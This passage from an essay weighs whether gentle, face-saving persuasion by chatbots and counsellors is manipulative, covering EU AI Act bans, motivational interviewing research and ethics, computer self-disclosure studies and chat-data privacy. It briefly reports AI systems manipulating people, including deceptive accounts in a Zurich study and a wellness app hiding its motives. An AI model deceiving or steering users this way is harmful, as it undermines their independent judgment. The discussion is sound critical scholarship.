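Researchers can study the subject with people who have agreed to take part. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested a model on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. They compared the AI with a non-AI baseline and debriefed participants afterwards (Google DeepMind, 2026). The Zurich team objected that paid volunteers in studies like this know someone is watching them and may behave differently. That is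 a real problem, but it is one for the researchers rather than for people who never volunteered.

### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act has banned some uses of AI to influence people since 2 February 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* summarises the two relevant bans. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially influence people's behaviour and are significantly harmful. Article 5(1)(b) covers exploiting vulnerabilities "due to age, disability or a specific socio-economic situation".

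Fear of embarrassment is not on that list. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 cover only the same three grounds, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Someone with severe social anxiety might be covered if the anxiety counted as a disability, but the man with the vaccine story would not be. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*.

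He would have to rely on the ban on manipulative techniques, which requires significant harm. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and its severity, duration and reversibility matter. The wellness app deceived him about its motives, but he ended up with a vaccination he was glad to have, so the ban probably does not cover the app. It might cover an app that used the same kindness to talk a diabetic out of taking insulin. The Zurich accounts were plainly deceptive, but it would be hard to show that awarding a delta had significantly harmed anyone.

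El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish between harm caused by the outcome of persuasion and harm caused by the process, such as damage to a person's independence of mind. The critic's complaint about lowered guards is mostly about process, while the Act applies only where a seriously harmful outcome has occurred or is likely. The guidelines do describe a better standard under the heading of lawful persuasion. Inside Privacy reports that a system is likely to qualify if it is transparent, makes free and informed consent easier, and complies with the law. The clinic's chatbot would probably meet that standard and the wellness app would not, but that alone would not make the app illegal.

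### Would all tact be suspect?

If a gentle manner exploits people, so does nearly every considerate conversation. Doctors lower their voices to give bad news, and friends wait until the guests have left before mentioning a mistake. Critics have made the same charge against motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that depends on acceptance. A blunt chatbot wouldn't be neutral either, because it would make the man defensive, which could distort his judgment just as much.

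Some philosophers accept that tact can be manipulative and see little wrong with it. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, counts it as manipulation to calm someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes more smoothly. But he thinks people depend so much on this kind of influence to get along that manipulation is not typically bad. Sarah Buss similarly argues that manipulation and deception are common and often harmless or even valuable, with courtship as her main example. If they are right, calling the chatbot manipulative does not show that it is doing something wrong, and the critic has to explain what is wrong with this particular use of kindness.

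The critic can make this case without condemning tact. In the encyclopedia's example, a man on his way to a job interview in a packed subway car cannot avoid bumping into people, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. Likewise, every reply has some tone, but that does not entitle a company to choose the tone that best stops people asking questions. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. Tact is compatible with that when people can still raise objections and get answers, as the man using the clinic's chatbot can.

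Scale also makes a company's tact different from a friend's. A friend mostly guesses at the right words, and the person she is talking to knows her well enough to tell when she is humouring him. A company can try a hundred wordings on a million users and keep whichever one leads to the most appointments. If that wording works by making people less critical, this could happen without anyone at the company intending or even noticing it. To find out, the company would have to test whether users who got the kinder wording could still spot a bad argument.

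## The middle position: motivational interviewing and when to steer

Counsellors have argued for decades about when they may use an accepting manner to change what someone does. A common answer is that they should accept every client but steer only some. Under this rule, a counsellor would be equally kind to a heroin user and to a couple deciding whether to have children, but would try to influence only the heroin user. On this view, counsellors may spare anyone embarrassment, but whether they may also push someone towards a particular outcome depends on the outcome.

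The argument began around motivational interviewing (MI), an accepting style of counselling that draws out a person's own reasons for change. The psychologist William Miller introduced it in 1983 and developed it with Stephen Rollnick. Addiction services had sometimes told clients who were ambivalent about drinking to come back when they were serious. Miller thought helping people resolve this ambivalence was part of a counsellor's job.

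### How a motivational interview works

*From Persuasion to Partnership* (Gates, Phythian and Britt, 2026) explains the four overlapping tasks of motivational interviewing (MI) for vets who want to use it with pet owners. Suppose the man who has told his family for years that a vaccine is dangerous now has a daughter at nursery, and a nurse uses the four tasks with him.

1. Engaging: the nurse asks what he has heard about the vaccine and listens without correcting him, so that he feels understood rather than assessed.
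2. Focusing: they agree on what the conversation is about, which is whether his daughter should have the vaccine this winter.
3. Evoking: the nurse draws out his own reasons for vaccinating her.
4. Planning: if he begins to lean that way, they work out what he would do next, such as whom to ring and what to ask.

Most of the steering happens during evoking. The man says, "I don't trust the people who make it, but three children at her nursery caught the disease last month, and that scared me." The first half of his sentence is sustain talk, a statement in favour of staying as he is, and the second half is change talk, a statement in favour of changing. The nurse responds only to the change talk, saying, "It scared you to see it come that close to her." He says he kept his daughter at home for two days and looked up what the disease does to small children. The nurse asks what he found, and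 he tells her about a complication he hadn't known of. After a few minutes he has explained why his daughter might need the vaccine, without the nurse arguing for it.

If she had replied, "You don't trust the makers," he would probably have talked about drug companies instead. Both replies are accurate and kind, but her choice between them influenced which side of the question he would spend his time on. MI counsellors do this deliberately, responding respectfully to sustain talk but trying not to get the client to expand on it.

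The nurse can also give him facts. She asks what he already knows about side effects and whether she may add something, then asks what he thinks of what she told him. Because he can say no, this threatens his sense of freedom less than unrequested advice would.

Miller (2012), in *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing*, expects motivational interviewing to work because people who argue for a position on something that matters to them, without feeling pushed, tend to move towards it. He connects this with Leon Festinger's research on cognitive dissonance and Daryl Bem's theory that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. A promise to change made at gunpoint does not have this effect. So on Miller's account, the gentle manner is considerate, and it is also one of the conditions for the technique to work.

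### What brings about the change

Studies of MI's effects mostly concern alcohol, tobacco and other drugs. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 review that found MI better than no intervention for alcohol, tobacco and cannabis use. *Use of the Dynamic Systems Development Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing* (Borsari, Delacruz and colleagues, 2026) describes MI's effects on substance use across several reviews as "small to moderate and variable".

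Researchers explain these effects in two ways. In the technical account, the counsellor's skills elicit change talk, which leads to change. In the relational account, the counsellor's empathy and acceptance help people change, regardless of what they say. The relational account is closer to the face-saving effect because it attributes the change to not feeling judged.

Magill, Apodaca and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process*, tested both accounts by combining 36 studies with 3,025 clients. Coders in those studies listened to sessions, counted each kind of remark and rated the counsellor's empathy and "MI spirit", which includes collaboration and respect for the client's autonomy. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. In the last five rows, a negative number means less of the problem behaviour at follow-up.

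| What Magill and colleagues related | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Number of MI-consistent remarks by the counsellor, and amount of change talk | 0.55 |
| Number of MI-consistent remarks by the counsellor, and amount of sustain talk | 0.40 |
| Share of the counsellor's remarks consistent with MI, and share of the client's statements favouring change | 0.11 |
| Share of the client's statements favouring change, and later problem behaviour | −0.16 |
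| Amount of sustain talk, and later problem behaviour | 0.19 |
| Amount of change talk, and later problem behaviour | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Counsellor's empathy, and later problem behaviour | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Counsellor's MI spirit, and later problem behaviour | −0.04 (not significant) |

These results partly support the technical account. When counsellors kept more closely to MI, their clients' statements leaned more towards change, and clients whose statements leaned that way did somewhat better later. But both links are weak. If they form a causal chain, multiplying them gives a negligible effect of about 0.02. They may not form a chain, since a client who has nearly decided to stop drinking will say more in favour of stopping, regardless of what the counsellor does. The two large correlations at the top of the table partly reflect session length, because longer sessions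 contain more of everything. Magill and colleagues concluded that more must be happening in these conversations than the theory covers.

They found no support for the relational account. If acceptance by itself changed people, the more accepting counsellors should have had better results. But nearly all the counsellors in these closely monitored trials were accepting, with average ratings above 4 out of 5, so the trials can hardly show what happens when a client feels judged. Miller and two colleagues gave some idea of this in 1993, when they found that clients of more confrontational counsellors put up more resistance. The coders in the trials also did not rate whether counsellors spared clients embarrassment, which is different from empathy.

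A New Zealand trial published by Sellman and colleagues in 2001 comes closer to separating acceptance from steering. All the participants received ordinary treatment for alcohol dependence. Some also received MI, and others received equally accepting counselling that did not try to influence the direction of change. Six months later, the MI group had significantly lower rates of heavy drinking than the undirected counselling group, which did no better than people receiving ordinary treatment alone. In that trial, listening without judging was not enough. Acceptance may keep people from becoming more resistant, but the change itself may come from something else.

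The pattern does not hold everywhere. *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV* (Hogan, Catley and colleagues, 2020) compared coded sessions with 62 patients against electronic records of when the patients opened their pill bottles. Neither the counsellor's technique, nor MI spirit, nor change talk predicted whether patients got better at taking their pills on time. This may be because people miss doses for reasons other than a lack of motivation. Gates and colleagues still read the wider research as showing that technique and relationship both matter, to degrees that vary by setting.

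### The vaccine trials

Trials with new mothers are closer to the man's situation. Arnaud Gagneur and his colleagues began these trials in Quebec, giving mothers a short MI session on the maternity ward within a day or two of the birth. In their first study, infants whose mothers had the session had 7.3% higher vaccination coverage at seven months than infants in the comparison group. But *Psychological mechanisms and interventions directed at vaccination attitudes* points out that the mothers in that group had either been screened out by the researchers or not consented. A mother who turns down a talk about vaccination may already be less likely to vaccinate.

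In *Promoting vaccination in maternity wards*, Gagneur, Battista and colleagues (2019) then measured mothers' attitudes before and after the session. Hesitancy fell by 40% and the intention to vaccinate rose by 12%. The comparison had no control group, so some mothers may simply have given the answers they thought the staff wanted, minutes after a friendly conversation.

*A postpartum intervention for vaccination promotion by midwives using motivational interviews* reports a randomised trial in Marseille and Toulon that dealt with both problems better. Midwives gave 733 mothers either an MI session of 10 to 30 minutes or a leaflet. Immediately afterwards, hesitancy, which a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, had fallen by 5.8 points more with MI than with the leaflet, and it fell most among the mothers who had been most hesitant.

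*Sustained impact of motivational interviewing on reducing vaccine hesitancy among postpartum mothers* (Ramalli, Cogordan and colleagues, 2026) reports on the mothers' hesitancy roughly seven months later. Average hesitancy had fallen from 32.5 to 24.1 in the MI group and from 29.9 to 25.8 in the leaflet group, so the drop was 4.3 points larger with MI. Adjusting for the mothers' characteristics and for who had dropped out more than doubled that advantage, to 10.1 points. The adjustment matters because only 407 of the 733 mothers (56%) answered the last questionnaire, and those who answered had been less hesitant to begin with. Some effect probably lasted, but its size depends heavily on a statistical model of the mothers who dropped out.

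The effect lasted longer than politeness towards a midwife would explain, which makes it more likely that some of these mothers really changed their minds. It is less clear whether they acted on it, because France requires eleven childhood vaccines, so most children get them anyway, and the trial was too small to detect a difference in vaccination. The trial also can't show that acceptance caused the effect, because a midwife, unlike a leaflet, can answer a mother's questions.

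Güler Sönmez and Fidanci reviewed research from 2010 to 2025 in *The Effect of Motivational Interviewing on Vaccine Hesitancy*. They call motivational interviewing (MI) a promising approach to vaccine hesitancy but want more randomised trials of its long-term effects. They also found that training healthcare workers in MI improved their communication but generally did little to reduce hesitancy.

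### Ambivalent people and firm beliefs

MI is mainly for people who are ambivalent. A counsellor can draw out change talk from a smoker who wants to quit but also wants a cigarette. Many of the mothers were in a similar position. The protocol for the second Quebec trial, *Promoting vaccination in the province of Québec*, attributes low coverage there mostly to ambivalence about whether vaccines are safe and effective. In the French trial, most mothers rated their intention to vaccinate above 8 out of 10 before anyone spoke to them. When the man was certain that the vaccine was dangerous, a nurse might have found almost no change talk to reflect. He is a better candidate now that he has begun to doubt the danger.

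Drawing out a person's own reasons also makes more sense for a decision than for a question of fact. A smoker knows better than any counsellor what he would gain by quitting, such as money or being able to run after his grandchildren. The man talking to the nurse has no such knowledge of the vaccine's side effects. If she asks only for his reasons to think the vaccine is safe, he reviews one side of the little evidence he has. He may reach a true belief this way, but the method would have been just as likely to persuade him if the vaccine had been dangerous.

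With the father's permission, the nurse can therefore give him evidence about whether the vaccine is safe, including the known risks. She can then ask what matters to him in deciding whether to vaccinate his daughter. His distrust of the makers is relevant to both questions, because a company's past conduct is some evidence about whether to trust its claims, and he may also not want to do business with it.

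Research on motivational interviewing provides little evidence about firm factual beliefs, such as a conspiracy theory. Of the samples Magill and colleagues analysed, 85% concerned alcohol or drugs, and the rest other behaviour, such as gambling or diet. The vaccine trials did measure attitudes, but few of the mothers were committed opponents of vaccination.

### Language models as counsellors

*A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model chatbot, built with the help of clinicians, that delivered MI to 106 smokers. An automated assessment classified 98% of the chatbot's remarks as consistent with MI, a higher rate than human counsellors achieve. The smokers' language suggested that they were fairly motivated to change, yet they rated the chatbot's empathy below that of typical human counsellors. This suggests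 that being accepted is not mainly a matter of hearing the right words.

Borsari and colleagues built a simpler chatbot for smokers, using machine learning and scripted sessions. They interviewed nine users, who said that anonymity helped them engage with it, but that its misunderstandings and poor rapport made this harder. The sample is too small to show how common these reactions are, but it suggests that a person can value anonymity and still miss being understood.

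Neither project shows that MI chatbots get people to stop smoking, and *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still describes the evidence on language models for MI as limited. Borsari and colleagues think the technical part of MI has the most research support and is the part developers can readily build into a chatbot. This matters for the ethics because a developer can program selective reflection without settling what the chatbot should steer people towards.

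### Miller's cases and the waitress test

In his 2012 paper, Miller distinguishes equanimity from equipoise, which people easily confuse. Equanimity is a calm, balanced way of being with clients, and he wants it in every session. Equipoise, which he wants only in some sessions, is a counsellor's deliberate choice not to favour either outcome of a client's decision. A counsellor can therefore be non-judgmental and still steer. She can also practise equipoise while having a private opinion, as a doctor may when explaining treatment options to a cancer patient.

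Miller goes through a series of clients to show when he would choose equipoise, or neutrality. He thinks it is not his business to steer someone who is deciding whether to have children. He is "a little more swayed" by a teenager considering whether to use condoms. He has no doubt about steering a man who injects heroin mixed with methamphetamine, particularly in an addiction clinic, where people expect him to. A drunk driver also endangers others, which gives Miller a further reason not to stay neutral. He feels even more urgency about a soldier who plays Russian roulette in his spare time. The last case is a sex offender thinking about new victims.

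No single rule produces this order. Having a child changes a life more than most drug use does, so Miller isn't going only by how much is at stake. The soldier mainly endangers himself but seems more urgent than the drunk driver, so urgency doesn't require harm to others either. The decision about whether to have children stands apart because the right answer depends on what the person wants. Nobody needs to know a soldier's values to see that he should put the gun down. The man's decision about his daughter falls in between. It depends partly on his values, but the danger of the disease does not, and his daughter and other children would bear some of the risk.

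Miller also passes on a test from the psychologist Terri Moyers. Would a waitress who spends ten hours a day on her feet, and whose taxes help pay the counsellor's salary, be content for the counsellor to have no opinion and not steer the client in any direction? She might well accept this for the couple deciding about children, but she would be unhappy with it for the drunk driver.

The waitress test is useful because it makes counsellors justify staying neutral, which those who worry about influencing clients may not think they need to do. The waitress would want to know why they had let a drunk driver talk himself into another evening out. The test is weaker as a justification for steering, because taxpayers can be wrong. In the 1950s, many would have wanted a counsellor to steer a gay man towards marrying a woman. The answer can also depend on the waitress. Most would probably want the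 nurse to encourage vaccination, but one who shared the man's fears would not.

In *Comments on “MI in Equipoise”* (2012), Miller suggests that therapists, unlike salespeople, feel uneasy about influencing a client's choice, especially when the client is unaware of it. He thinks therapists influence choices whether they mean to or not. Carl Rogers, who founded client-centred therapy, denied that he favoured some client statements over others, but Charles Truax analysed transcripts of his sessions in 1966 and found that he did respond selectively. Miller concludes that counsellors have to decide whether to steer, because otherwise they may do so by accident.

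### Decisional balance and what it does to commitment

For counsellors who choose equipoise, Miller recommends decisional balance, a procedure that gives equal attention to the reasons for and against a change. Benjamin Franklin described a version in a 1772 letter to a friend who faced a hard decision. He divided a sheet of paper into two columns, listed the arguments for and against over several days, and crossed out those that seemed to cancel one another. A counsellor using decisional balance does much the same in conversation. If the man mentions his distrust of the makers and his fear of the disease, the nurse asks about both and includes both in her summary.

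For years, many counsellors also used this procedure as part of MI, to help people change. Research suggests that it often works against that aim:

- In a 2006 trial, Carey and colleagues gave heavy-drinking students MI with or without a decisional balance. Among the 509 participants, MI alone reduced drinking. When the counsellors added the decisional balance, students did no better than a control group. The researchers thought that the exercise had reminded students of what they enjoyed about drinking.
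- Nenkov and Gollwitzer ran four experiments, published in 2012, in which people considered the good and bad consequences of pursuing a goal of their own. People who were still undecided became less committed to the goal, while those who had already decided became more committed.
- LaBrie and colleagues found in 2006 that students drank less after a decisional balance, but their interviewers had gone on to explore only the reasons for drinking less.

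Two meta-analyses on student drinking covered many of the same studies but reached opposite results. One found smaller effects when a programme included a decisional balance, and the other found larger effects. The second wrongly counted two studies as including the procedure, and most of its other studies were designed in ways that made it impossible to isolate the procedure's effect.

In the 2013 edition of their textbook, Miller and Rollnick advise counsellors not to use decisional balance when they want an ambivalent client to change. They reserve it for when the counsellor wants to stay neutral, such as when a client is deciding whether to adopt a child or donate a kidney. In those cases a drop in commitment need not be a failure. Someone who was drifting towards giving a kidney to a brother, and who hesitates after listing the risks, may now understand the decision better and may avoid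 regretting it later.

The effect of giving both sides equal time can therefore depend on whether the person has already decided. A counsellor who does this may leave an undecided drinker less likely to stop. Someone who has already decided may become more committed to the decision, apparently because they answer the objections by dwelling on the reasons they already had. Tetlock and his colleagues saw something similar when people who had taken a position expected to justify it. If this also happens with beliefs, a balanced conversation held before the man had any doubts might have made him more certain that the vaccine was dangerous. However, the experiments were about goals, and people may treat evidence about a vaccine differently.

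### Black and Forsberg's objection

Someone has to decide which aims justify steering. Defenders of MI sometimes suggest that the method itself rules out the bad ones. Gates and colleagues, for example, warn that MI techniques can become manipulative without the spirit of MI, which includes compassion and acceptance of the client. Miller and Rollnick say it would be unethical to use MI to sell a product, fill beds in a private clinic or get people to join a research study.

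Black and Forsberg (2020), in *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care*, doubt that the spirit of motivational interviewing (MI) can settle when steering is acceptable. Respect for autonomy would allow a bookmaker to use MI to encourage a thrill-seeker to place large bets, since that is what the thrill-seeker wants. It can also rule out steering that Black and Forsberg think is permissible, such as steering an HIV-positive client towards warning sexual partners even if the client would rather not. Compassion would stop the bookmaker, who is out for his own profit, but not a well-meaning practitioner who is mistaken, such as an oncologist who sincerely believes that another round of chemotherapy would be best when there are strong reasons against it. Combining the two principles is also difficult, because they conflict whenever a patient refuses something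 that would do him good.

Miller and Rollnick offer another safeguard. They hold that MI cannot work unless the change fits the client's own goals or values in some way. If they are right, a counsellor cannot use MI to make clients act against what they care about, so clients had reason to make any change that results.

Black and Forsberg call this standard "very ethically undemanding" and also doubt that the claim is true. A counsellor can reinforce any remark that favours the change, including a passing one that has little to do with what the client cares about most. Black and Ásgeir Helgason made the same point in 2018, warning that MI may distort a decision "by minimising potentially cogent reasons against that choice". Miller's explanation for MI also supports their doubt, because if people move towards whatever they hear themselves argue for, the effect does not depend on whether the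 argument is good or the value is central to them.

The reply partly answers the worst fears about MI. Research on how MI works has found only weak correlations, which is not what we would expect if it could talk people into anything. But even if MI works only with a client's own values, most people have values that support either choice. The man wants to protect his daughter, and he also wants to make up his own mind without pressure from companies or officials. A nurse who favours vaccination could draw out the first wish, a campaigner against vaccines could draw out the second with the same warmth and skill, and both could truthfully say that the reasons were his.

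Black and Forsberg do not conclude that counsellors should give up MI. They point out that the alternatives, such as ordinary advice or doing nothing, also have ethical problems. They want people to judge each use by its likely benefits, its effect on autonomy and the circumstances, but don't want to leave that judgment to individual counsellors or institutions. They think counsellors should accept that MI may sometimes be manipulative and discuss openly when the benefits justify that risk.

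In their HIV cases, they think it is generally acceptable to steer patients towards taking their medication, because it protects both the patients and other people. They would also steer patients towards telling anyone they might infect. When a patient is deciding whether to tell relatives and there is no risk of infection, they generally recommend decisional balance. Telling relatives may bring support, but in some communities it brings violence, and the patient is usually the one who knows the family.

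They allow one exception, for counsellors who may lack the skill to stay neutral. Staying neutral is harder than steering, because it is easy to favour one side by accident. A counsellor who promises a neutral conversation but doesn't provide one has misled the client. Black and Forsberg suggest that it may be better for her to say openly that she favours disclosure. The nurse could likewise tell the man at the start that she recommends the vaccine and will ask mostly about his reasons for having it. If her questions still helped him decide, he would have known that she was steering him.

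## Whether people feel less judged by a machine

A nurse who is good at motivational interviewing can make the man feel accepted, but he may still have to face her at the next appointment. The arguments for and against sparing him embarrassment both assume that he would feel less judged by a machine. Researchers have mostly tested whether people admit embarrassing facts more readily to a computer than to a person. They have rarely tested the assumption on people who are changing their minds.

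### Answering sensitive questions

*Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) combined the results of 39 experiments published between 1969 and 1994. In each, some people gave personal information on a computer, while others gave it to an interviewer or on paper. The paper expresses the difference in disclosure as d, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. A d of 0.62, for example, means that the average person at a computer disclosed more than about 73% of those who faced an interviewer.

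| Experiments included | How much more people disclosed on a computer (d) |
|---|---|
| all 39 | 0.33 |
| computer compared with a face-to-face interview | 0.62 |
| computer compared with paper | 0.20 |
| sensitive questions, such as drug use or mental health | 0.35 |
| less sensitive questions | 0.16 |
| published 1969–1982 | 0.63 |
| published 1983–1986 | 0.28 |
| published 1987–1991 | 0.44 |

The computer's advantage over an interviewer was three times its advantage over paper. Paper can't judge anyone either, so most of the benefit probably came from removing the interviewer. The benefit was also smaller in the newest experiments, from 1992 to 1994, than in the earliest ones. Weisband and Kiesler thought people might have become less in awe of computers, or computer forms might have come to look more like paper ones.

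Later research is mixed on whether people answer more candidly on a computer than on paper. Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, pooled 460 comparisons covering 125,672 people. People reported more socially undesirable behaviour, such as illegal drug use, on a computer, especially when the behaviour was highly sensitive and they answered alone. But *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires*, which pooled studies of personality and mental health questionnaires, found a difference of only 0.01 between computer and paper in how far people slanted their answers to look good. Using a computer may help people admit to things they have done without changing how flatteringly they describe themselves.

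Removing the interviewer has a clearer effect. Gnambs and Kaspar cite a review of seven studies in which people typically reported illicit drug use 1.3 times as often when they filled in the survey themselves. In *Comparison of the ACASI Mode to Other Survey Modes*, Phoo and colleagues (2022) reviewed 21 papers from Asia and sub-Saharan Africa and found that people reported some sexual behaviours more often to a computer than to an interviewer. They also cite an earlier meta-analysis in which people did not always report more to the computer.

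People who disclose more may be careless or exaggerating rather than more honest. But a 1996 study by Tourangeau and Smith, cited in Joinson and Paine's *Self-disclosure, Privacy and the Internet*, suggests greater honesty. When people typed their answers into a laptop, men reported fewer sexual partners and women reported more. If men tend to gain standing by claiming more partners and women tend to lose it, both groups were doing less to protect their image.

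### Talking to someone unseen

A chatbot answers back, so a conversation is a better comparison than a form. *Self-disclosure in computer-mediated communication* (Joinson, 2001) reports three experiments. In the first, people volunteered more about themselves when typing to each other than when talking face to face. In the second, everyone typed, and pairs who could also see each other over a video link disclosed about as much as people talking face to face, while pairs who could not disclosed more. In the third, reminding participants that they might have to account for themselves also affected how much they disclosed. Joinson concluded that being unseen makes people worry less about answering to others and pay more attention to their own thoughts and feelings.

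Other researchers got a different result. *An experimental test of processes underlying self-disclosure in computer-mediated communication* (2009) reports an experiment in which 81 pairs, each a man and a woman, talked by text, by text with video, or face to face. Adding video to text made no difference to how much people disclosed, but both computer groups disclosed more than the face-to-face group because they asked each other more direct questions. Across the wider research, however, people have on average disclosed more face to face than online.

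People may therefore tell a chatbot more because it keeps asking questions. If it asks the man what first worried him about the vaccine and follows up three times, he may say a lot without feeling any less embarrassed than he would with a nurse who asked the same questions.

### The interviewer on the screen

The best test of whether a machine in particular makes people feel less judged is an experiment led by Gale Lucas, a social psychologist at the University of Southern California. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014) recruited 239 adults through Craigslist for a spoken interview with a virtual woman on a screen. She asked about topics such as sleep, nodded, and said things like "I'm sorry to hear that".

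The experimenters told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the interviewer. They told the others that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and was choosing what the interviewer said. In both groups, a person actually ran some of the interviews and software ran the rest. This let the researchers separate the effect of believing that someone was listening from the effect of someone really listening.

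Afterwards, participants rated statements about whether they had feared the interviewer's judgment. Those who believed they were talking to a computer scored 16.5 on average, against 18.6 for those who believed a person was in control. The paper reports this difference as d = 0.75, but its own averages and test statistic imply about 0.4. On a separate questionnaire, the group who believed they were talking to a computer also showed less impression management, or effort to present themselves well (d = 0.37). Whether a person or a computer actually ran the interview made no detectable difference to either score.

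These are modest effects from about 145 people. The researchers had excluded roughly 60 others for giving the wrong answer when asked who had controlled the interviewer, so those who remained may have been the ones who took the instructions most seriously. Being watched by a stranger in another room is also an unusual kind of human company. One participant in that group complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." They might have been comfortable with a kind doctor in the room. The experiment is good evidence that people feel less judged by a machine than by a hidden observer, but weaker evidence that they feel less judged by a machine than by someone they trust.

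The advantage may also shrink as machines become more lifelike. Joinson and Paine cite a 1996 experiment in which people presented themselves more favourably to a talking face on a screen than to plain text. Gratch and colleagues mention research by Vardoulakis in which people who dealt repeatedly with a virtual human slanted their answers more over time to look good, while people using a text system did so less. If the same is true of today's assistants, the man might feel more judged by one with a face and a voice than by one that only uses text.

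### What chatbot users say

People who ask chatbots for personal advice often say they feel less embarrassed than when they ask other people. Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, between June and August 2025. All had asked an AI how to handle a situation with someone in their lives. Jimmy, a 27-year-old automotive technician, said he felt embarrassed when he asked other people for help, "like I owe them a favor", but not when he asked an AI. Leon, 26, liked that the AI never became impatient when he repeated himself.

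Both men were talking about not wanting to be a nuisance, rather than the embarrassment of having been wrong. That is closer to the reason someone searches the web before ringing a friend. An AI can also spare the man who made the claim about the vaccine the embarrassment of being a nuisance, but that isn't why he has kept defending the claim.

Several participants had the opposite problem with their friends. Kelly said that her female friends almost always took her side and blamed the man she was seeing, when she wanted someone objective to help her analyse the situation. Carina, a 19-year-old student, sometimes wondered whether she had done something wrong, but her friends and family backed her. These women went to an AI for an honest judgment that people close to them were too loyal to give, and they seem to have valued its apparent neutrality.

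Wan and Hwang recruited people who already used AI this way, so the interviews cannot show how common these feelings are. People who had tried it and felt foolish confiding in a machine would be less likely to volunteer. Many participants also said they turned to AI only when they had no other way to solve the problem.

### Telling a secret and giving up a belief

Most of this research is about disclosure. A man who tells a computer that he uses cocaine already knew that he did, and is only more willing to say so. To revise a belief, he also needs a reason to think something different, and making him less embarrassed does not give him one.

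Feeling unjudged makes it easier to admit both doubts and beliefs that other people would laugh at. If a chatbot asks the man what he thinks of the vaccine and he doesn't feel judged, he may admit for the first time that he has doubts about his claim. But he may also say for the first time that he thinks the doctors are all in on it, which he would have been ashamed to tell a nurse. A researcher counting disclosures would score the two alike.

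Besides impression management, Gratch and colleagues' questionnaire measured self-deception, which is closer to revising beliefs, with items such as "I am a completely rational person". Believing that the interviewer was a computer had no significant effect on self-deception. The researchers had expected this, because feeling anonymous should make people more honest with others but not necessarily with themselves. The experiment was too small to rule out a slight effect, but the result fits Deutsch and Gerard's view that people have their own expectations to live up to even without an audience.

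The disclosure research therefore supports only the first half of the face-saving effect. People probably do worry a little less about being judged for speaking openly when they think no person is listening, though the difference varies with the setting. To find out whether people also revise their beliefs, researchers have to measure those beliefs, as Ballot and colleagues did in their experiment with AI and human labels.

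### When anonymity strengthens the group

Anonymity can also make people follow a group more closely. In the social identity model that the social psychologists Tom Postmes and Russell Spears helped to develop, anonymity hides what makes each person different. People who are thinking of themselves as members of a group then see themselves as more typical of it and follow its norms more closely, while people who are thinking of themselves as individuals are more likely to follow their own standards. Postmes and Spears argued that this influence of group membership is missing from an older theory, described by Joinson (1999), in which anonymous people lose some of their self-restraint because they worry less about how others will react and are less aware of themselves.

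In 1998, Postmes and Spears combined 60 studies and found that people in anonymous groups tended to follow whatever norm applied in the situation. In an experiment published in 2001, they and two colleagues primed groups to value either efficiency or friendliness before a discussion by computer. Anonymous groups followed the primed norm, while groups whose members could identify one another did not.

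The man's belief may be part of belonging to a group of parents who distrust official medicine. If he opens a chatbot after an evening on their forum, he may answer as a member of the group, even though the others can't see him. He may feel freer to do so if the chatbot seems to speak for the health authorities and cannot hold anything against him. A question about his own daughter might lead him to think as her father instead.

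This prediction is less certain for a chatbot than for a group discussion, because the experiments mostly involved people talking to one another. Someone alone with an assistant has no group in the conversation to conform to. Deutsch and Gerard's anonymous students also went along with the majority less often than those who sat face to face. But the students in that experiment had only just met and had little reason to see one another as part of the same group. Privacy may do less to make people open to revising beliefs that mark their loyalty, such as political or religious ones, than beliefs about which line is longer.

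### Unjudged but recorded

In Lucas's experiment, some of the participants who thought they were talking to software were really talking to a person who could see and hear them. Because they didn't know this, they were no more afraid of being judged than the participants who really were talking to software. A company can likewise make people feel that nobody is listening while it stores everything they type.

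Weisband and Kiesler warned in 1996 that if people let down their guard because of a false illusion of privacy, the world had found "an easy, cheap way to obtain sensitive information from people". Most of Wan and Hwang's participants felt secure with AI, especially because they thought it protected their privacy. People are often warier of companies online. Joinson and Paine cite a 1999 report that almost 95% of internet users had refused to give a website personal information when asked, and that over 40% had given false details. If a chatbot feels like a confidant, people may tell the company behind it things they would not have entered on its registration form.

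Such conversations can end up for sale, as users of Character.AI found in late 2026. The service lets people talk to invented characters, sometimes for months, and stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) records that its owner filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. The owner then prepared to auction the platform along with the chats. One bidder's $10 million deal required a court order transferring the chats without asking users for consent again, Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*.

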